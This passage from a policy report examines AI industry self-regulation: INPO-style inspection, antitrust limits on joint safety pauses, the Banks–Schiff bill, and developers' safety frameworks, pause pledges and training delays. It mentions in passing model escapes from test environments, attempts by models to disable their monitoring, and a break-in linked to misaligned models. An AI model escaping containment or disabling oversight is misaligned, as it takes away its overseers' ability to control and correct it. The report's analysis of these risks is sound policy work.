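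Finding the inspectors would be harder. INPO borrows much of its staff from the utilities it inspects, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn secrets worth a great deal to Google. The oil commission heard the same worry about drilling technology. An AI authority could rely on permanent staff, paid industry salaries as INPO's are, or temporarily bar borrowed staff from returning to related work. Either option would cost more than INPO's system.

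AI self-regulation would also need a way to measure safety. Emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors are easy to count and closely related to the danger of an accident. AI developers could count escapes from test environments or attempts by a model to disable its monitoring, but a company that looked harder would find more and appear less safe. INPO's grades avoid some of this problem because inspectors also use their own judgement.

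The main weakness of the American plans is that no federal regulator would supervise the Standards Authority. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office have powers of their own, but neither has agreed to act on the authority's findings. There is also no joint insurer that could withdraw a member's cover. A developer that received a rating equivalent to a 4 could therefore leave the authority or decline to explain itself.

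Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes to close this gap with a supervised body modeled on FINRA. Every developer would have a seat on the board, a federal agency would have to approve the independent directors, and the body could require expert testing before a model's release. He concedes that the industry might capture it. FINRA's record also suggests that formal powers don't guarantee good conduct, though a body without them would be even less likely to secure it.

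The authority's founders could copy some of INPO's better practices without waiting for Congress. INPO does not lobby, because its members think lobbying would damage its credibility. The oil commission considered this so important that it wanted any new safety institute kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's lobby. James Ellis, INPO's former head, told a Hoover Institution seminar that INPO also benefits from working only on nuclear safety and from dealing directly with chief executives.

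Penalties are more difficult because members can resign and because, as King and Lenox point out, antitrust law often limits how far an industry body can punish firms for breaking a collective agreement. The chemical association's lenient enforcement was partly a response to that law. Three AI companies that together dominate their market would attract much closer attention from antitrust regulators.

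## Can competitors lawfully agree on limits to research?

Antitrust law restricts some of what a safety standard might require of rival firms, such as holding back a product or dropping a line of research. A common standard can therefore add legal costs.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued all four companies in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation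 (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public expressions of support may not be enough. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. In the earlier example, five firms each saved $10 million by sharing the cost of a test. If sharing it exposed a firm to a 4% chance of paying $300 million in tripled damages, the firm's expected cost would be $12 million, which is more than it saved.

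### Two tests in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them whatever the firms' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

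Safety is a weak defence under either test. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court applying the rule of reason may therefore count a better product as a benefit but ignore a gain in public safety. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. He doubts that a company's lawyers would want to rely on this.

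The table shows how American courts would probably treat different agreements between AI developers. The entries on pauses follow *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). The entry on a release threshold applies the same reasoning to a case the paper doesn't discuss separately.

| What rivals do | Likely test | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a testing method that each may use or ignore | Rule of reason | Low |
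| Exchange safety findings and incident reports | Rule of reason | Fairly low, unless they also reveal prices, costs or launch plans |
| Promise not to release a model that crosses a common threshold | Unclear | Substantial, but lower if an independent auditor applies objective tests |
| Agree to pause research together | Probably illegal per se | High |
| Pause because a law requires it | Neither | None |

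The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives shared testing methods some protection from antitrust law. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and the work of standards bodies under the rule of reason, and it can also limit damages to the actual loss. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), so it protects firms that write a test together much better than firms that promise one another to abide by the result.

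Suppose five developers adopt the same test for a model's hacking ability. If each decides for itself what to do with a model that fails, they have agreed only on how to measure a danger. Promising one another not to release such a model would be an agreement to limit output. Each could instead sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell all five to stop when any one developer's model fails. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still hold back the other firms' products.

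He also points out that a pause is more credible if the companies commit firmly to it, notify and check one another, and punish cheating. These steps also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. This is a difficulty for self-regulation, which seems to work better with inspection and penalties.

European law takes a similar approach. The EU treaty bans agreements that limit production or technical development, but allows those whose benefits are large enough and reach consumers. A 2023 regulation exempts much joint research in advance, on the reasoning that such research is most likely to bring progress when partners contribute complementary skills. The exemption does not cover agreements between rivals to hold technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

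### The carmakers' agreement on pollution control

American carmakers had faced a similar charge half a century earlier. In the early 1950s, scientists identified car exhaust as a major cause of smog. The federal government encouraged the carmakers to work together on devices to reduce it, according to Time, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents and technical data. They also agreed that none of them would announce a new device, or release information about it, without the others' consent. A federal court described these terms in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973).

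The consent rule gave every carmaker a veto. Suppose each of four firms independently has an even chance of wanting to introduce a device in a given year. The chance that at least one introduces it is 94% if each firm can act alone, but 6% if all four must consent.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing pollution controls. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, both sides accepted a consent decree, a court order that settles a case without a trial. The carmakers refused to sign any settlement in which they admitted liability, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*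 (1970).

No court therefore decided whether the carmakers had delayed anything. Dozens of states, cities and individuals then brought their own suits. Some alleged that the carmakers had held back a system to control fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, for about one year in California and three years elsewhere. But by 1973 the plaintiffs had conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay, and the judge dismissed their demand that the carmakers fit pollution controls to older cars. He ruled that antitrust law protects competition and can't be used to clean the air. He still called the results of the joint programme "less than spectacular" and wrote that some firms had often used it for selfish ends. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit appeals court dismissed the suits of 22 states and others (*In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*).

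The plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in the 1973 case that the carmakers were "now competing like crazy" on pollution control. This suggests that the joint programme had slowed research, but the strict exhaust limits Congress passed in 1970 would have increased competition anyway. The case is good evidence that a joint safety programme can give firms a way to delay safety research, but weaker evidence that the carmakers did delay it.

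The original decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emissions technology. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to relax the decree, but the court set the change aside because the department had skipped the required procedure, including public comment (*United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981)). The version the court later approved, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), allowed joint research but still banned agreements to delay a device or limit its development. The carmakers also had to send the department a copy of any agreement to restrict publicity about their research.

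AI developers could use the same division, sharing safety research while each decides when to apply it. A joint pause would not fit that division, though the reason for it would be very different from the carmakers'. The carmakers allegedly held back safety technology that cost them money, and competition might have made them adopt it sooner. AI developers are discussing limits on capability research, a kind of research that competition encourages. But an AI standard could repeat the carmakers' mistake if it let members veto the publication of a new safety method or capped each member's safety effort.

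### Guidance, exemptions and the Banks–Schiff bill

Supporters of legal reform argue that doubt about the law can deter cooperation even when a court would probably allow it. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may need to warn a rival quickly, but lawyers can be slow to approve the conversation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes this case on behalf of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject. The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have since asked for public comments on new ones.

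New guidelines would probably be the quickest remedy. Firms can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but the review often takes months. Neither would protect firms from suits by private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so neither would have prevented the September lawsuit.

A statute could do more. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create an antitrust exemption. Schiff's announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against foreign adversaries that copy American models. Banks's office (2026) called it a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor".

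The bill would still cover a good deal of safety research. Rivals could exchange information about listed risks, including help with weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement by AI. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of a model to reduce those risks. The bill could therefore cover a joint ban on letting models rewrite their own training code.

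Under the bill, firms that wanted to agree on limits to their work would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, but would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. A developer that stood to gain from a rival's delay might find this hard to prove, so some legal doubt would remain. The government could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

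The bill also leaves gaps in its protection of competition. It sets no time limit on a joint pause, and it would keep the notices secret, so customers might never learn of a pause. It expressly bars firms from using the information-sharing exemption to fix prices or organise boycotts, but includes no such ban in the exemption for joint limits on development. The requirement that the purpose be exclusively safety would probably still rule out price-fixing.

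The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's tracker page, *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), lists no later step. The House version has nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI at one stage of negotiations on the annual defence bill. Like the other AI bills, the Banks–Schiff bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

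There are other ways to change the law. Felstead suggests amending the joint research act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and are open to review. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety. Federal antitrust law generally exempts private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises, so the state would need staff who could oversee the companies. Congress could also require a pause under defined conditions, and the firms would then be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves to stop.

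Antitrust specialists questioned by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, most often preferred guidance to an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety, because they have no expertise in safety and would then have to consider many other social goals.

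Critics also distrust the companies' motives, fearing that an exemption would help incumbents. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. But a company could sincerely want regulation and need an exemption until it arrives. Ferguson may be more open to guidance, because he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines.

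The administration opposes a broad exemption, but it also told the companies behind the planned Standards Authority to agree on standards among themselves.

### Has legal doubt stopped any cooperation?

The clearest example comes from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum. He testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The lack of discussion may have mattered, since Meserole said distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. But he speaks for companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption, and preventing distillation protects their profits as well as the public.

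The evidence on safety research is thinner. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often describe their lawyers' antitrust worries as an obstacle. It also cites a 2024 analysis by LawAI, which predicted that cautious lawyers would block most cooperation between ordinary staff at rival companies. Neither source identifies a safety project that a company abandoned for legal reasons.

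Some independent evidence comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some firms hesitated to share information about threats because advisers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies issued guidance to reassure firms, and Congress passed an antitrust exemption 20 months later. Just Security argues that the exemption made the law much clearer, but gives no figures on whether firms then shared more.

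Legal doubt does not seem to be the main obstacle to cooperation in AI, because cooperation continued after the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement the following March, and later in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Cooperation might still have grown faster with clearer rules. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust regulators may explain why the two companies did not test unreleased models, but they also had a commercial reason to keep those models secret. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers already have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

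Two developers could find out whether antitrust law is what keeps them from cooperating by asking the Justice Department to review a plan to test each other's unreleased models. If the department approved the plan and they still did not go ahead, something else was probably stopping them. Companies could also record which joint projects staff proposed, which ones lawyers rejected and why. This record would be better evidence than general statements about legal risk, especially if an outside reviewer could check it.

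## What AI developers have done under shared commitments so far

In Seoul in May 2024, AI developers jointly promised to publish safety frameworks. Two and a half years later, most of the leading firms have done so, but at least four have since weakened their pledges to stop work on a dangerous model. None has published enough about its research to show whether the commitments changed it.

### Who published a framework

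By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can have prompted at most nine of the 12. Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu AI, still had no full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

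METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, when there were only three. All three had capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The 12 it compared in December 2025 are less alike.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Missing from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updates | 12 | None |
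| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

At Seoul the firms promised both to set risk thresholds and to stop developing a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them. Only seven of the 12 frameworks include both elements, and three of those come from firms that had frameworks before Seoul. The commitments may therefore have produced four such frameworks in 19 months, from Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. METR recorded only what each framework says, and the companies may not act on them.

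The frameworks mostly cover the same dangers. Eleven of them cover biological or chemical weapons, but only six cover AI that automates AI research, the danger that worried developers most in 2026. Their thresholds also differ. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology if it helps novices more than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Google DeepMind's if it adds to the expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's, so a developer that copies the outline of a rival's framework still has to decide how much risk to accept.

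### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, published its latest safety grades in July 2026. Seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The companies did best at disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's top grade for sharing information was a B+, compared with a B− for safety frameworks and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of far more capable AI. Disclosure is also the clearest requirement in the shared commitments, but it costs less than the other two, and firms might have done it anyway.

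The reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the internal safety group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release over senior executives' objections. At xAI, they found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

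A signature at Seoul was a poor guide to a company's grade. Two signatories, xAI and Mistral, ranked below Alibaba, which had not signed.

These grades have weaknesses. Each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute publishes only averages, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Some reviewers also campaign on AI risk. More than a quarter of the indicators concern information sharing, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without making its models safer. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use.

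### Promises to pause

The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. All four (Google DeepMind through its parent) had signed the Seoul commitments. It is arguable whether the changes broke those commitments, and no one has the authority to decide. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

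OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in its original 2023 policy, committing to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company had always kept the right to revise the policy if other developers did not make similar commitments, and it rewrote the whole document on 24 February 2026.

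The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The two sets of measures can differ widely. Suppose a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, but it recommends that the industry have a strong argument that even a well-funded team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Meeting that standard would probably take much better security.

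The policy gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change. It said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also reported that the safeguards it had already introduced came at a reasonable cost. It therefore gave up the promise because of what it expected later levels to require, before keeping the promise had become very expensive.

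An appendix contains narrower promises about highly capable models, which depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close competitors have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
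| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and a rival is careless | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

A common rule is most needed when a developer is in a close race with a careless rival, but a shared standard could also help when every competitor is careful. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors' safeguards only if it has "strong evidence" of them, and it expects often to lack that information. Audits of every developer against the same criteria could provide the evidence, and Anthropic would then have to delay if its own safeguards fell short. A shared standard could limit research fairly directly in this way, but the audits do not exist yet.

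Frequent changes also make it harder to hold a company to its framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy in 2026. Two revisions changed how the company would recognise a dramatic speed-up in AI research, a threshold that Anthropic admits has been hard to define. The company handles its duties under laws such as California's in separate documents, so the state's power to punish a firm for breaking its published framework may not cover every promise in the voluntary policy.

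Frameworks can still affect what a company does. OpenAI's framework may have contributed to its decision to pause its largest training run in August 2026, though the company might have paused after the Hugging Face break-in even without a written policy.

### Figures on safety research

No frontier developer regularly publishes how much money, how many people or how much computing power it devotes to safety research. Most published figures come from one-off announcements.

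The most informative staff reassignment came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced a training delay. The company was moving more than 100 technical employees from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Pretraining is the long first stage in building a model, reinforcement learning refines its behaviour, and inference is running the finished model. These employees had been making models more capable, so the move is better evidence of a change in direction than the temporary transfer of 150 product engineers earlier in the year. Its size is hard to judge, because 100 people would be a fifth of a research group of 500 but a twentieth of a group of 2,000. They might also return to their old teams.

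The best-known figure for computing power comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI smarter than people, over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

Other statements are vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gave no number, and he counted public information and lobbying for regulation as well as research. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the company may have disclosed little about one. Counts of published papers can't show how much safety research firms do, because they miss the research that firms keep secret.

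Some evidence suggests that a rule a company sets for itself can lead to safety research. Anthropic's policy required stronger protection against biological and chemical misuse once its models became capable enough. To meet that requirement, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, and activated the full set of protections in May 2025. Some other companies have since built similar classifiers. This fits Karnofsky's argument that firms will pay for safety research if they need the results to release a product. However, the evidence comes from Anthropic itself, and its rule predates the Seoul commitments.

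### Calls for a slower pace

In late July 2026, employees of rival companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace at which AI research is automated. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this automation, and 1,386 employees of frontier developers have now signed it.

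The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The statement is good evidence that people inside the industry believe the race described by the economic models is real, but it did not commit their employers to anything.

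In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees, who check whether the company follows its safety practices. He wrote that he wanted a slower pace because AI was helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress sharply since the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned models might do. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House accord, a shared text that includes outside auditors or evaluators, came 17 days after the essay.

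Evaluators alone may change little. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said that companies also need common ways to measure safety and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, no incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart.

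As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents these steps as a voluntary start on the law he wants Congress to pass, which would set a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first.

### How much time the delay buys

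Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the model they train in January may be better than the one they would have trained in November.

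The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

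These estimates measure only lost time. Six weeks of better security and alignment work could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule, so the transfer of 100 staff may reduce the risk more than the delay does.

Critics think the steps are far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the new measures to slowing to 85 km/h.

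Outsiders also can't easily check whether the delay set Anthropic back. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips for the next stage of work on them. Embedded evaluators could answer that question if they were free to publish what they saw. After the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and not just ad hoc decisions.

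Anthropic's delay is not evidence that shared standards work, because no shared standard required it. If the delay is real, it is some evidence against the most pessimistic account of the race, in which no firm can risk slowing down alone. It better fits the earlier two-firm example, in which only a small cut in speed was worthwhile. Anthropic has made a small cut itself and is asking Congress to impose larger ones on all firms.

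### What a shared standard can take credit for

Developers have changed their conduct a good deal since 2023, but most of the changes have a more likely cause than a shared standard.

| Change | Most likely cause | Part played by a shared standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three frameworks before Seoul | Anthropic's example, which others copied | None |
| Nine more frameworks by December 2025 | The Seoul commitments, imitation and coming laws | Probably substantial |
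| Fuller frameworks in 2026 | Legal deadlines in the US and EU | Indirect, through laws that drew on voluntary frameworks |
| Weaker promises to pause | Competition and doubts about feasibility | Failed to prevent them |
| Training pauses in summer 2026 | Security incidents | Little |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | The Hugging Face break-in and faster progress | None at first, though the accord may spread the practice |
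| Anthropic's training delay and staff transfers | Its own decision, perhaps with Congress in mind | None required them |

The Seoul commitments are the most plausible cause of the nine later frameworks. The evidence is strongest for Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, because the California and EU rules matter less to them than to the large American firms. But the firms that signed may have been the ones already willing to publish a framework.

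The law probably did more than voluntary standards to improve the content of developers' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Voluntary standards still deserve some credit, since Anthropic reports that they informed the laws in California, New York and the EU.

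Government action also affected releases more than any voluntary commitment did. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Competition for staff may spread good practices without any standard. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He reports similar but less frequent effects among customers and in the media. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but it is another possible explanation for why frameworks look alike.

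None of this is evidence that a shared standard has moved research money toward safety. The 14-day wait may provide a better test in 2027. If rivals adopt it before any shared standard requires it, imitation or public pressure would be the more likely explanation. If they adopt it only after the planned Standards Authority makes it a rule, and before Congress acts, the case that the standard caused the change would be much stronger.
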